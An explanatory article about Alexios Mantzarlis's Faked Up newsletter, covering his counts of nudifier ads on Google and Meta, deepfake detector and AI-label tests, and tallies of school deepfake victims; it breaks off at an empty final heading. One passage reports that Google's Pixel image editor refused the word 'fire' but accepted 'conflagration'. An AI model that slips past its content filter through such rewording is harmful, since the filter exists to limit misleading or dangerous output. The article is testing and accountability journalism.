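# Faked Up: Alexios Mantzarlis's newsletter on deepfakes, nudify apps and digital deception

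## The newsletter, its author and the merger into Indicator

Faked Up was an email newsletter about online deception that Alexios Mantzarlis, a former fact-checker and Google employee, published from May 2024 to the spring of 2025. He wrote about election deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people), scam advertising, state propaganda and conspiracy theories. Nearly every issue mentioned apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The newsletter is best known for his counts of the ads that Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran for these apps. In May 2025 he merged it with a newsletter by the journalist Craig Silverman to form Indicator, a publication the two still run. Indicator's website holds the old issues.

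Mantzarlis called these apps "undressers" or "nudifiers". A nudifier is an app or website where a user uploads an ordinary picture of someone and gets back an AI-generated sexual image or video of that person. The user needs no technical expertise, according to Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The results are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. The term also covers real photographs, such as those a former partner leaks. In the first issue, now in the Indicator archive, Mantzarlis allowed that AI porn generators could in principle have legitimate uses, but he described nudifiers as tools of harassment and cited their use against high school girls in Brazil, Spain and at least two US states.

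Mantzarlis's reporting on nudifiers relied on two kinds of public data, ad libraries and traffic estimates. An ad library is a searchable database of the ads a platform has run, with some facts about who placed them. A traffic estimate is an outside firm's estimate of how many visits a website gets and where the visitors come from, modeled without access to the site's own logs. In the first issue, he used a figure from one such firm, Similarweb, which estimated that the nudifier site ClothOff drew 4.4 million visits a month, about 1 million of them from unpaid search results. Nobody outside the site can check such a number directly. It is good enough to support his point that ClothOff had a large audience and that search engines supplied a fair part of it, but too imprecise for close comparisons between sites or months.

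### Mantzarlis's career

Mantzarlis came to the subject from political fact-checking. He was managing editor of Pagella Politica, Italy's main political fact-checking website, and presented weekly fact-checks on a prime-time talk show on RAI, the national broadcaster. From September 2015 to February 2019 he was the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a global coalition of fact-checking projects. He writes on his personal website that he helped draft the fact-checkers' code of principles there and "shepherded" their partnership with Facebook, under which outside fact-checkers label false posts on the platform. He then spent five months as a TED fellow, researching whether the public could take a meaningful part in platforms' decisions about information quality. He returned to that question in Faked Up when writing about crowdsourced fact-checking, in which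 a platform's users write and rate the corrections.

He joined Google in August 2019, first as News and Information Credibility Lead, where his work included getting fact-checks in front of users. As a manager on the product policy team for Google Search, he led content policy for factual accuracy, including Search's response to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. He also worked as a principal on the Trust & Safety intelligence team, where he helped product teams fight what he calls "involuntary synthetic pornographic imagery" and launched a red team for generative AI. A red team attacks its own company's system, in this case to find out what harmful content the system will produce.

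According to his website, Mantzarlis left Google in May 2023. His biography on Indicator's about page lists five years there, but August 2019 to May 2023 is less than four. The dated account is more precise but doesn't explain the discrepancy. He now directs the Security, Trust, and Safety Initiative at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City.

Mantzarlis brought to the newsletter a working knowledge of content policy from his years at Google. Content policy is the set of written rules by which a platform decides what to remove, restrict or leave alone. In the first issue, for example, he complained that nudifiers triggered richer search features, which search companies typically withhold from harmful material. Google's experimental AI summary highlighted a giveaway of ClothOff's free coins, and Microsoft's Bing suggested nudifier searches to people who had typed only "undress".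 He did not object to Google returning a link to ClothOff when someone typed its name, since he considered that normal for any legal website. Someone who had never worked on search policy might easily have objected to both without distinguishing them, and the company could then have answered the weaker objection.

He drew on the same experience when he wrote about face-swapping apps in an early September 2024 issue, also in the Indicator archive. These apps can look harmless in Apple's App Store while their makers advertise them elsewhere for making fake nudes. "I used to write content policy," he wrote, and acknowledged that evidence from outside a platform can be tricky to use for enforcement. He still thought the stores should take an app's marketing at face value when its makers openly promoted it for creating nonconsensual nudes.

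His career also created a conflict of interest, because he was reporting on Google, which had recently employed him, and on Meta, whose fact-checking partnership he had helped to set up. A reader could reasonably suspect him of leniency towards old colleagues, or of holding a grudge. Mantzarlis disclosed his connection to Google often, if informally. In the third issue, *Personalized persuasion, fact-checking on Threads and so much impersonation* (2024), he introduced a preprint by mostly Google-based researchers as the work of "several good humans I used to work with". When YouTube, which Google owns, copied X's crowdsourced fact-checking feature, he joked in *YouTube goes Birdwatching* that he had probably tweeted about the original more than any other Google employee.

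His fondness for Google is plain. After testing its AI-written search summaries in May 2024, he criticised how they blended good and bad sources but praised the company's "awesome Search quality teams" in the same item, which Indicator has kept online. Still, he faulted Google Search in the first story of the newsletter's first issue, and he counted nudifier ads on Google before he counted them on Meta. Sceptical readers could also repeat many of his searches, at least while the ads and pages stayed up. Since the merger, there have also been written rules. Indicator states in its standards that he holds no Google shares, that he discloses his IFCN role whenever he writes about the network, and that neither the publication nor its founders accept money from companies they cover.

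### Dates, format and price

Faked Up's numbered series began in May 2024, not in 2023. Issue 3 is dated Wednesday 22 May 2024, and the Substack original of issue 7, *Faked Up #7* (2024), is dated exactly four weeks later, 19 June. Counting back at one issue a week puts the first on Wednesday 8 May. The contents are consistent with that date. Mantzarlis discussed an OpenAI announcement of 7 May in the first issue, and in the second, which Indicator also hosts, he described a search he had run on 13 May.

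Faked Up came out mostly weekly, with gaps. Issue 16 appeared in early September 2024, about two weeks later than an unbroken weekly run would have put it. The last issue of that year, *Destination deception 2025* (2024), was a 45-minute podcast with three academics, two of them colleagues at Cornell, in which Mantzarlis announced a break until 8 January. *OpenAI wants a cut of the deepfake disinfo market* (2025) appeared on 2 April. The latest issue that can be dated is *Doubling down on denialism*, from mid-April, in which he wrote about executive orders President Trump had signed the week before. It is unclear whether another issue followed before Indicator opened in May.

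*Faked Up* started on the newsletter platform Substack and probably left before the merger. Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, lists 41 *Faked Up* posts on Substack and describes the newest, issue 34, as two months old. That issue dates from around the end of January 2025, because Mantzarlis wrote in it about the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, which was then in the news. The newsletter was weekly and Mantzarlis was still publishing in March and April, so it had most likely moved. The most likely destination is Ghost, a rival publishing system whose own directory lists *Faked Up* under the same description, "digital deception, dreck and disinformation". This evidence is indirect, and no announcement of a move confirms it.

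A typical issue took about seven minutes to read and contained dozens of links (41 in issue 3, 65 in issue 7). It opened with a joke about its imaginary sponsors (flammable waste and "misinformation amoebas" in issue 3). Then came "Top Stories", usually six or more items. Some were a paragraph on another outlet's investigation or a summary of new research. In issue 3, Mantzarlis explained an experiment in which 500 people chatted by text for five minutes with either a human or an AI. Of those who got OpenAI's GPT-4, 54% thought it was a person, compared with 67% of those who got a human. One or two stories were longer and included something he had found himself by testing a product, searching an ad library or writing to a company's press office. A numbered list of headlines came next, followed by a few oddities. By September 2024 he had added a quick news paragraph at the top and, at least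 once, an old map with a mistake in it at the bottom.

Mantzarlis made corrections openly. When the magazine Rest of World retracted a story he had summarised, he kept his summary but struck it through and explained why in a footnote. In issue 7 he added a note that a tweet he had shared was gibberish and probably a troll's work. He wrote most of the newsletter alone, though Reletter also lists Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, as an author.

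Readers could subscribe for free or pay. Reletter classes the newsletter as "freemium", and in the first issue Mantzarlis offered up to 12 months of free access to readers who recommended it to friends. The Substack copies of issues 3 and 7 are labelled "Paid", and *Faked Up #3* (2024) stops at a paywall partway through the top stories. Free subscribers may still have received both issues when they came out, because Substack lets writers put older posts behind a paywall later.

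In the September 2024 issue, Mantzarlis gave his clearest explanation of why he wrote so much about nudifiers. In a footnote to a story about 222 nudifier ads on Meta, he said that he was "sick to my stomach" of writing about nonconsensual synthetic imagery and had covered it in 15 of 16 issues. He wrote that he would give the topic a break if he did not think it among the most harmful forms of digital abuse and if others were doing enough to fight it. His count probably includes brief mentions. Issue 3 covers the topic only through two links in its list of headlines, so it is either the one exception or was counted because of those links. He had chosen the subject by issue 1, where he argued that most content moderation involves hard trade-offs but stamping out nudifiers does not.

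### The merger

Craig Silverman had worked on false information in the media for longer than Mantzarlis. From 2004 to 2015 he wrote Regret the Error, a blog about journalists' mistakes and corrections that became part of Poynter and the basis of a book. He founded Emergent, a site that tracked rumours in real time, during a research fellowship at Columbia University, and later became media editor of BuzzFeed News. He then spent nearly four years at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, covering platforms, disinformation and online fraud. Roush (2025) reported his departure on 14 April 2025 in *ProPublica reporter Silverman departs*.

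Silverman's own newsletter was ten years older than Faked Up. As he recounts in *About Digital Investigations*, it began in 2014 alongside Emergent, became the Fake Newsletter at BuzzFeed News, and moved to Substack after briefly using another service. It was free and mainly instructional, with techniques for investigating accounts, websites and images, examples of good reporting, links to tools, and some analysis. Silverman also edits the Verification Handbook series, which the European Journalism Centre publishes as a free guide to checking online material.

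Indicator launched in May 2025, and one of its early weekly briefings is dated 23 May (Indicator, 2025). *June 6 Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2025) described the publication as the merger of Faked Up and Digital Investigations and offered new members a 20% discount. The two newsletters overlapped in subject. Mantzarlis brought a weekly digest of news and research and a habit of testing whether platforms followed their own rules, while Silverman brought how-to material and long experience of tracing the people behind deceptive accounts. In *Welcome to Indicator!* the founders addressed both "engaged citizens" and professionals (journalists, analysts, researchers, and the trust and safety staff who enforce platforms' rules) and promised to teach investigation as well as publish it.

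The Friday briefing remains free. Members pay for the investigations, practical guides, a library of summarised academic studies and a monthly workshop where the founders demonstrate tools and methods. Much of the teaching covers open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using publicly available material. Subscriptions brought in more than 90% of revenue in the first year. The rest includes advertising, which Indicator runs in the briefing and a monthly podcast and marks as sponsored.

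By 2026 Indicator, which is based in Toronto, counted more than 12,000 free readers and over 440 published investigations, briefings and guides. The readership figure doesn't show how many people pay, so it measures reach and is little guide to income. Indicator's membership page lists two prizes from the same year. The World Association of News Publishers named it a global winner for countering disinformation, and its nudifier reporting won the first CJF Hinton Award for Excellence in AI Safety Reporting, from the Canadian Journalism Foundation. Indicator has also added a database of more than 7,500 investigative tools and a "Lab" tier that gives subscribers AI agents for research and monitoring.

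Mantzarlis spends 80% of his working time at Cornell Tech and the rest on Indicator. Even so, his Indicator author page lists 25 pieces between 28 August and 25 November 2026, including a briefing every Friday, 13 in all.

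## Counting nudifier ads on Google and Meta

Mantzarlis found 15 nudifier ads on Google in August 2024. His counts of ads on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, made in September 2024 and January 2025, were 222, 377 and 8,010. The four totals don't form a trend, because the Google count came from searches he ran himself and the two largest Meta counts cover a single network of nudifier sites.

### Google Search, August 2024

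Google had only recently banned these ads. Its *Policy update* (2024) barred advertisers, from May, from using Shopping ads, the product listings beside search results, to promote services that generate, distribute or store synthetic sexual content, or instructions for making it. The ban took effect across Google's other ad products on 30 May, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Disallow Services For Deepfake Sexual Content* (2024).

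On 31 July Google also announced that it would lower the ranking, in unpaid search results, of sites from which it had already removed a lot of fake explicit imagery. Mantzarlis, who knew the teams involved from his time at Google, welcomed the change in issue 12 but said it dealt with only half of the problem. It could hurt sites that host fake nudes for anyone to browse, such as MrDeepFakes, which got 60% of its June traffic from unpaid search results. Nudifiers were also getting millions of visits from Google Search, but they typically don't publish the images they make, so the change leaves most of them unaffected.

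Mantzarlis thought Google was wrong not to act against nudifiers in its search results. Its advertising policy did cover them, so he tested whether Google enforced it. Over about a week, he ran nine searches related to AI undressing and found 15 different ads for ten apps or websites among the results marked as sponsored.

He had a practical reason to search as an ordinary user would. Google's ad library has no keyword search, as Craig Silverman pointed out in a guide republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). An investigator who already knows an advertiser's name can see its other recent ads there, but can't search for all ads on a subject. Mantzarlis did report on some advertisers' wider activity. One appeared to have run hundreds of Google ads, mostly for legitimate uses of AI but including a couple for an undressing tool. Another had run at least 15 and offered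 users the names of female celebrities as suggested tags.

Many of the ten services sold both text and image tools, and Mantzarlis acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether nonconsensual nudes were their main business. This matters less for judging Google's enforcement than for describing the companies, because an ad offering to undress people breaks the rule whatever else the advertiser sells. Nine searches by one person are too few to show how common such ads were, and another user might have seen different ones. But Google had promised to ban these ads altogether, so even a few showed that some ads were getting past the ban.

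Mantzarlis blamed the ads on mistakes by Google's staff or by the software that screens them. He wrote that the company was not getting rich from these sites or "willfully turning a blind eye", but he complained that the teams fighting this kind of abuse needed more resources.

A Google spokesperson told 404 Media, a technology news site that followed up the story, that the company had reviewed "the ad in question" and permanently suspended the advertiser. The response addressed only one of the 15 ads, for ten products, that Mantzarlis had found. A week later, he wrote that Google had taken down "several" of the ads.

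### Meta, September 2024

In issue 12, Mantzarlis mentioned that the news outlet Context had found four face-swapping apps from Apple's App Store advertising on Meta's platforms. On 4 September, in *Faked Up #16* (2024), he reported at least 222 ads on Meta for five nudifiers, each of which also had an app in Apple's store, Google's store or both. He separately described Instagram ads for what looked like augmented-reality undressing filters, which he suspected did not work.

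One of the five was Crushmate, also known as Crush AI, a network of nudifier websites that all offered the same service. It advertised from eight Facebook pages and sent people to several web addresses. Mantzarlis took this as a clear attempt to avoid detection.

Mantzarlis emailed Meta, Apple and Google the day before publication. Meta investigated and removed most of the ads under its sexual exploitation policy, according to the copy of the issue on Indicator. Google later blocked one of the related apps, and Apple did not reply.

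The removals did not stop Crush AI for long. Mantzarlis (2024) reported in *Brazil's disinformation takedowns lack transparency* that on Sunday 8 September he collected 377 ads for it from 16 Facebook and Instagram pages. This was less than a week after Meta's intervention, and it was more ads than he had previously found for all five nudifiers together. By Tuesday night Meta had taken down 15 of the 16 pages, and a spokesperson said that it was "continuing to remove the ads". Meta acted quickly both times, but only after an outsider had sent in the evidence.

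In the same issue, Mantzarlis tried to find out whether the ads worked. Similarweb estimated that the network's main site had 130,000 visitors in August and that 80% of them, or roughly 104,000, came from social media. All of that social media traffic came from Facebook and Instagram.

The estimate is for August, before either of his September counts, so the 377 ads can't have produced those visits. Crush AI had probably been advertising successfully for some time before he noticed it. People can also reach the service from Facebook without clicking a paid ad. In early September, a reader told 404 Media that it was promoting itself on Facebook Marketplace, where users sell things to one another.

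### Crush AI in January 2025

The largest count, 8,010 Crush AI ads on Facebook and Instagram, appeared in issue 32 on 15 January 2025, according to Indicator's copy of the issue. Four weeks later, Senator Dick Durbin cited the issue in a letter to Meta and wrote that the company had run at least that many in the first two weeks of the year (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Quartz's *Meta sues AI-powered 'nudify' app* gives the same period. Over 14 days, that is about 570 ads a day.

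The daily figure depends on those dates, and SiliconANGLE (2025) gives different ones. It reports that the "more than 8,000" ads ran between the autumn of 2024 and the start of 2025. If that period began in early September, the average would be about 60 a day. Durbin's dates are probably more reliable, because he was writing within a month and cited the newsletter directly. Even with his dates, the average of 570 may not be the number of new ads placed each day, since some of the 8,010 could have started in December and still been running in January.

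There are also two sets of traffic figures. According to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*, Mantzarlis used Similarweb data to show that three Crush AI domains had around 240,000 visitors combined, 90% of them from Facebook or Instagram. That would mean Meta's platforms sent about 216,000 visitors. In the letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Durbin wrote that four domains had 263,119 visits in December 2024, of which 237,420, again 90%, came from Facebook or Instagram.

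Mantzarlis found a fourth domain late in his reporting, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, 240,000 may be the number of visits from Meta alone (237,420), rounded, and 404 Media may have mistaken it for the total. In that case, taking 90% of 240,000 applies the percentage twice, and the result, 216,000, is too low. The letter's figures are safer to use because they include both the total and the part that came from Meta.

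404 Media credited Mantzarlis with the traffic figures and did not produce its own estimate. Its article *Senator Pushes Zuckerberg on "Perverse Abuse" of Nudify Ads* described him as the first to track the traffic Meta was sending to Crush AI. The 90% figure became widely known, but the versions of it in the press and in Congress all come from one newsletter issue and one firm's model.

404 Media made its own count and found about 350 active ads for the three domains, and more than 5,000 overall. That total is lower than Mantzarlis's 8,010, even though his figure covers only two weeks and 404 Media counted ads from any date. The most likely explanation is that Mantzarlis searched more widely. Crush AI used dozens of advertiser profiles and many web addresses, so a search limited to three domains would miss part of the network. The fourth domain had around 230 live ads when 404 Media published,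 too few to close the gap unless many more had already ended. The two outlets may also have searched at different times, while Meta was deleting ads. Both counts show that Meta had accepted thousands of ads for a service its rules prohibited.

Meta removed the ads for the three domains after Mantzarlis reported them. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had also acted against the accounts and web addresses involved, and added, "This is a highly adversarial space and bad actors are constantly evolving their tactics". Crush AI did keep replacing its accounts and addresses, so blocking the ones Meta already knew about achieved little.

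But the ads changed much less. Most of the recent ones had the same format, a real woman's social media video paused and turned into a nude image. Meta did not answer 404 Media's specific questions about why it had failed to detect them. The European non-profit AI Forensics had recently found that Meta promptly removed nude images when a user uploaded them as ordinary posts, but left the same images up when they ran as ads. Changing tactics can't explain that result, because the images were identical. In Meta's defence, nudifier ads often contain little nudity, which makes them harder for automated filters to catch, as Mantzarlis wrote on Indicator that June.

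### How far the numbers can be trusted

Ad-library counts are best read as minimums. Silverman explained in the GIJN guide that Meta's library shows most non-political ads only while they are running. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, however, the library keeps any ad shown to someone in the European Union or associated territories for a year after its last appearance.

Most of the ads 404 Media counted probably survived because of this exception. If about 350 of more than 5,000 ads were active, over 4,600 had ended, and Meta would normally have kept those only if Europeans had seen them. An ad that ran only in the United States and ended before anyone searched for it would have left no public trace. Investigators also find only the ads they know how to look for. Meta's own records suggest a much larger total. In its later lawsuit, the company counted more than 87,000 ads from Crush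 AI's maker as of February 2025, according to Duffy's *Meta sues maker of explicit deepfake app for dodging its rules*.

Changes to the library can also make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones. In an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished, Reuters obtained internal documents about how Meta had responded to Japanese regulators who searched the library for scam ads. Meta staff identified the regulators' likely search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparently fraudulent ads they found. They later used the tactic in other markets, and Meta made searches show active ads by default.

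Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that deleting a scam ad from the library also removes it from the platform, so fewer ads in the library means fewer ads for users to see. Each deletion does remove an ad from the platform, but if staff clean up the most popular searches first, those searches will make the platform look cleaner than it is. The documents concerned scams, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that Meta did the same with nudifiers. Still, anyone who repeated Mantzarlis's searches and found fewer ads would have to rule out changes in the library before concluding that enforcement had improved.

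A count of ads is also a poor measure of exposure. Some of *Faked Up*'s 8,010 ads might have reached a large audience and others almost nobody. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) notes that Meta's ad library gives spending, targeting and delivery data for political ads but not for others. Meta discloses more about ads shown in the EU, and Indicator was able to report that a later set of nudifier ads reached millions of users. The count may also overstate the number of different ads, because an advertiser can upload the same video many times from different pages.

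Crush AI's visit count is from December and its ad count is from January, so the ratio of about 30 visits per ad is meaningless.

The traffic figures are estimates, and they count visits rather than people, so one user can be counted many times. Some of Crush AI's addresses redirected to others, so adding up several domains could count the same visit twice. The figures also leave out anyone who used a nudifier through a phone app.

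Similarweb's percentages are probably more reliable than its totals, because Meta's share stays the same if the model overstates or understates every source of traffic by the same proportion. The August and December estimates also agree that most visits came from Facebook and Instagram, but they could share the same error because both come from Similarweb.

Crush AI was small by industry standards. Its 263,119 visits in December were about 6% of the 4.4 million a month that Similarweb had estimated for ClothOff earlier in 2024. The research firm Graphika found that 34 nudifier services together had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, a figure cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper that maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images. Mantzarlis's figures support the finding that Crush AI got nearly all of its audience from Meta, which prohibited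 its ads but took money to run them. Because the service was so small, the figures don't show that Meta supplied most of the industry's users.

Neither kind of data measures how many images people made or how many people were harmed. A visitor might leave without uploading anything, or might make fake nudes of a dozen classmates. Surveys come closer to measuring this. More than half of the 557 American teenagers in a George Mason University survey said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one image, and more than a third said they had been victims of one, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Both figures are self-reported, and the first includes teenagers who made images only of themselves. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said restrictions by social media companies may have limited effect because many teenagers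 already know how to reach these tools directly or through messaging apps. Crush AI seems to have depended on ads far more than Steel's comments would suggest, at least in the months Mantzarlis examined.

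## Platform tests, case tallies and reporting on misinformation

Outside his work on ads, Mantzarlis usually had much less data. Some of his stories are based on three searches or three photographs, and others on news reports, interviews or a list of suspicious accounts.

### Tests of search summaries, detectors and AI labels

In issue 16, he tested Search Highlights, a TikTok feature that uses AI to summarise search results, and reported on three queries, according to the copy at Indicator. The summary for "proof that earth is flat" included the claim that NASA publishes fake images of the Earth's curvature. The one for "how to recognize reptilian people" described them as people who "walk very strangely" and don't blink. The summary for "pyramids built by aliens" was milder and described the pyramids' construction as a mystery.

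Like Mantzarlis's nine Google searches for nudifier ads, the three TikTok queries prove that a fault exists but not how common it is. He picked searches likely to produce conspiracy theories and gave no ordinary ones for comparison. He had a good reason to choose them, because TikTok suggested them to people who typed broader terms such as "pyramids", so users could find a conspiracy theory without looking for one.

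Later that September, he tried Reimagine, a feature on Google's Pixel 9 phone that adds objects to a photo from a typed description. He put fire and armed drones into pictures of the United Nations building. Google rejected the word "fire" but accepted "conflagration". He then ran three of the edited pictures through TrueMedia's free deepfake detector, which rated all three "uncertain", as he wrote in an issue now at Indicator. Eight hours later, TrueMedia emailed to say that its human analysts had flagged them as likely manipulated.

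Instagram and Threads didn't label the pictures either. Meta had promised to label only images whose files carry certain metadata, so it had kept its word. Mantzarlis objected that the promise covered too little.

The test used pictures of a building, which may have made detection harder. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* suggests that some detectors struggle with complex scenes because their makers trained them mostly on faces. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector spots fake portraits.

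Mantzarlis returned to detectors in issue 33, on 22 January 2025, under the headline "Deepfake image detectors flop basic test", and reported another failure that March. Indicator has continued the series, testing seven detectors in August 2025 and picking one winner. A year later it looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled five of them. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) also concluded that detection remains difficult. It used more than 500,000 deepfake images, enough to measure error rates, which can't be done with a handful of pictures.

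His early checks of AI labels had the same limits. By June 2024, other outlets had found Meta's label on genuine photographs, including one about 40 years old, and had triggered it by erasing a tiny spot from a picture. In issue 8, Mantzarlis reported that labels were missing from obviously synthetic pictures on Instagram and from two pieces of AI-made material he had uploaded to Threads. Nobody could tell how often either kind of error occurred.

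For *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, published in October 2025, Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

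Mantzarlis repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what he posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. The two audits used different mixes of files, so small changes between them mean little. But TikTok's improvement looks real, because the only AI videos it labelled in the first audit were made with its own built-in tool, while all the files in the second came from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

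These percentages depend heavily on which AI tools the auditor uses. According to *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by the news-industry standards body IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta's AI site did not seem to attach Content Credentials, the industry's standard metadata on how a file was made. Testing more OpenAI files would have raised the scores. Labelling rates for deliberately deceptive material are probably lower than the audits found, because people who want to deceive can choose tools that don't add such metadata.

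### Counting teenage victims

Mantzarlis also kept a running count, compiled from news reports, of under-age victims of nudifiers at schools. In June 2024, after police arrested a boy over fake nudes of about 50 students at a Melbourne school, the count reached 174 victims in seven countries. In issue 7, now at Indicator, he called it an undercount because it included only incidents that someone had detected and an outlet he followed had reported. The Melbourne case made up more than a quarter of the total, so missing a single news story could change the figure substantially.

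By September, Mantzarlis had evidence that his tally was missing many cases. South Korean police had recorded 527 reports of illegal deepfake pornography between 2021 and 2023. The figure for teenagers was 342, which he noted was twice his own total. The two numbers measure somewhat different things, since the police counted all deepfake pornography and he counted only nudifier cases at schools, but his count covered several countries and theirs only one. He was more careful with a viral map of 500 South Korean schools and other educational sites where deepfakes had supposedly targeted students, noting that the teenager who made it had not verified the reports.

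In 2026, Indicator and WIRED published a successor to his tally, a map of 88 school incidents in 28 countries that affected more than 640 students. Indicator acknowledges that many of the news articles behind the map don't give a number of victims, so the true total is higher even for these 88 incidents. Two newsrooms working together can also find cases that one newsletter writer would miss, so the increase from the 174 students in his tally doesn't measure how fast the problem grew.

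The map is also a poor guide to where the problem is worst. WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* puts only about a dozen of the cases in Australia and East Asia combined, although South Korean police had already counted hundreds of teenagers. The advocacy group Encode has tried to make its own map of US cases less dependent on news coverage by adding a form that lets victims report incidents anonymously, according to Tech Policy Press' *Digital Exploitation*. Anonymous reports can fill gaps, but they are harder to verify than published ones.

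Surveys can count victims no journalist has written about, and they produce far larger numbers. UNICEF has estimated that as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexual deepfakes. In a survey by Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. In *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, Indicator's list of studies with his summaries, Mantzarlis calculated that this was about 1 million teenagers.

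Thorn surveyed 1,200 young people in all, according to Education Week (2025), so the 6% represents about 70 respondents at most, which is a small sample for an estimate of a million. Mantzarlis added that even a tenth of his estimate would be a huge figure, and it would be more than 150 times the total on the map.

The best-known survey figure comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reported that 15% of US public high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the 2023–24 school year. This is not the share of students who were victims, because hundreds of students can hear about the same incident. CDT's extrapolation to 2.3 million students is likewise an estimate of how many had heard of such an image.

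Mantzarlis used the 15% to suggest that there might be as many as 225,000 deepfake nudes in American schools. He seems to have misplaced a decimal point, since 15% of 15 million students is 2.25 million, and neither number is a count of images. If we arbitrarily assume that 200 students heard about each incident, 2.25 million students would correspond to about 11,000 incidents. Mantzarlis allowed for double counting and false answers and still expected tens of thousands of cases. That is plausible, but the answers to CDT's question can't confirm it.

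Much of the gap between the tallies and the surveys probably exists because few incidents become news. Somebody has to discover the image and tell an adult, and then a reporter has to hear about it. Laird and colleagues found that students were more likely than teachers to have heard of a sexual deepfake at their school (15% against 11%), and that only 34% of students thought their school was good at catching those who shared them. Surveys can also overcount when students repeat rumours or misunderstand a question. The map gives a minimum, with a published source for every case, and the surveys give a rough idea of how far the real number exceeds it.

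### Brazil's takedown orders and the US deepfake bills

For some subjects, Mantzarlis relied on experts and documents. In issue 17, he examined how Brazil's courts make platforms remove disinformation, consulting two fact-checkers, two scholars of technology law and a law student, and using platforms' transparency reports. Brazil had just banned X. Mantzarlis explained that the immediate cause was X's failure to obey an order about the intimidation of police officers, though many people saw the ban as a fight over disinformation.

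Brazil's legislators had never defined disinformation. A 2020 bill that would have done so did not pass, which left the matter to judges. In October 2022, the electoral court allowed its president to act alone in ordering the removal of material identical to what the court had already taken down. Platforms that took more than two hours to comply faced fines of about $20,000 for each additional hour.

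The takedown orders are confidential. The most thorough independent review Mantzarlis knew of, by the Brazilian fact-checkers Lupa, covered posts linked to just 37 requests, which X had released for a US congressional report. The platforms' own figures helped only a little:

| Platform | Figure | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 222 links removed under 90 court orders in 2022, against 66,000 videos removed under its own election rules | No data on how many people saw either group |
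| Google | Electoral law was the reason for 36% of removal requests in the second half of 2022, and 3% a year later | Some disinformation requests may appear under defamation |

Google's figures probably fell because Brazil held a presidential election in 2022 and not in 2023. TikTok's figures show that courts ordered a tiny share of its removals, but one widely seen post can matter more than thousands of obscure ones. Mantzarlis concluded that too little information was available to honestly assess the scale and fairness of the courts' decisions. The evidence supports this limited conclusion, but it doesn't show that the orders were unfair.

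His reporting on US law was more speculative, because the laws had not yet been passed. In June 2024 he counted five bills in Congress on deepfake nudes and asked the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel whether they would survive a free speech challenge under the First Amendment.

Sobel argued that deepfake nudes don't fit the usual legal categories. Privacy law deals with the exposure of true private facts, but a nudifier invents an image from a photograph that may be public. Defamation law deals with falsehoods that people may believe, but viewers often know that these images are fake, and a large "false" label would not undo the harm. The remaining category is outrageous expression, which American courts have often protected, as in flag-burning cases. There are exceptions, such as the existing US ban on "morphed" images that place identifiable children in sexual scenes. Sobel thought that if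 this ban is constitutional, a ban on deepfake nudes might be too.

According to the Indicator issue, he told Mantzarlis that a law would have a better chance if it banned sharing the images rather than making them and addressed documented harms such as harassment. Mantzarlis came away worried that courts might strike down a federal ban. He had written to other legal scholars, but none replied in time, so the article presents only one expert's theory.

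By March 2025, the Senate had passed one of the five bills, the Take It Down Act. It would criminalize publishing deepfake nudes and require platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Free-speech groups feared that officials would abuse the removal power. Mantzarlis took that risk seriously, but his Indicator article *The real problem with the Take It Down Act is not free speech* criticized the bill instead for doing nothing about the companies that make and sell nudifiers. He predicted lawsuits against teenagers "but not the grown-up AI grifters" who supply them.

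Sobel's analysis helps explain why Congress might have left the companies out. A law against nudifiers regulates the making of images, and he considered that harder to defend in court than a law against sharing them. Mantzarlis cited Sobel's work in the article but did not discuss this point.

He also doubted that removal requests would reach most of the images, because people often pass them on in direct messages or show them to others in person. Students in CDT's survey named social media as the most common way of sharing deepfake nudes, but CDT counted direct messages on those platforms as social media, so its figures don't show whether he is right.

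In the bill's favour, Mantzarlis cited a test of X by researchers at the University of Michigan and Florida International University. They posted 50 deepfake nudes of invented people from ten accounts, then reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within a day, but none of the others within three weeks. The sample is small, but such a clean split is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that X acts faster when it has a legal incentive. Mantzarlis concluded that the bill was inadequate and open to abuse, but perhaps still the best option available.

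### Fake broadcasters on TikTok

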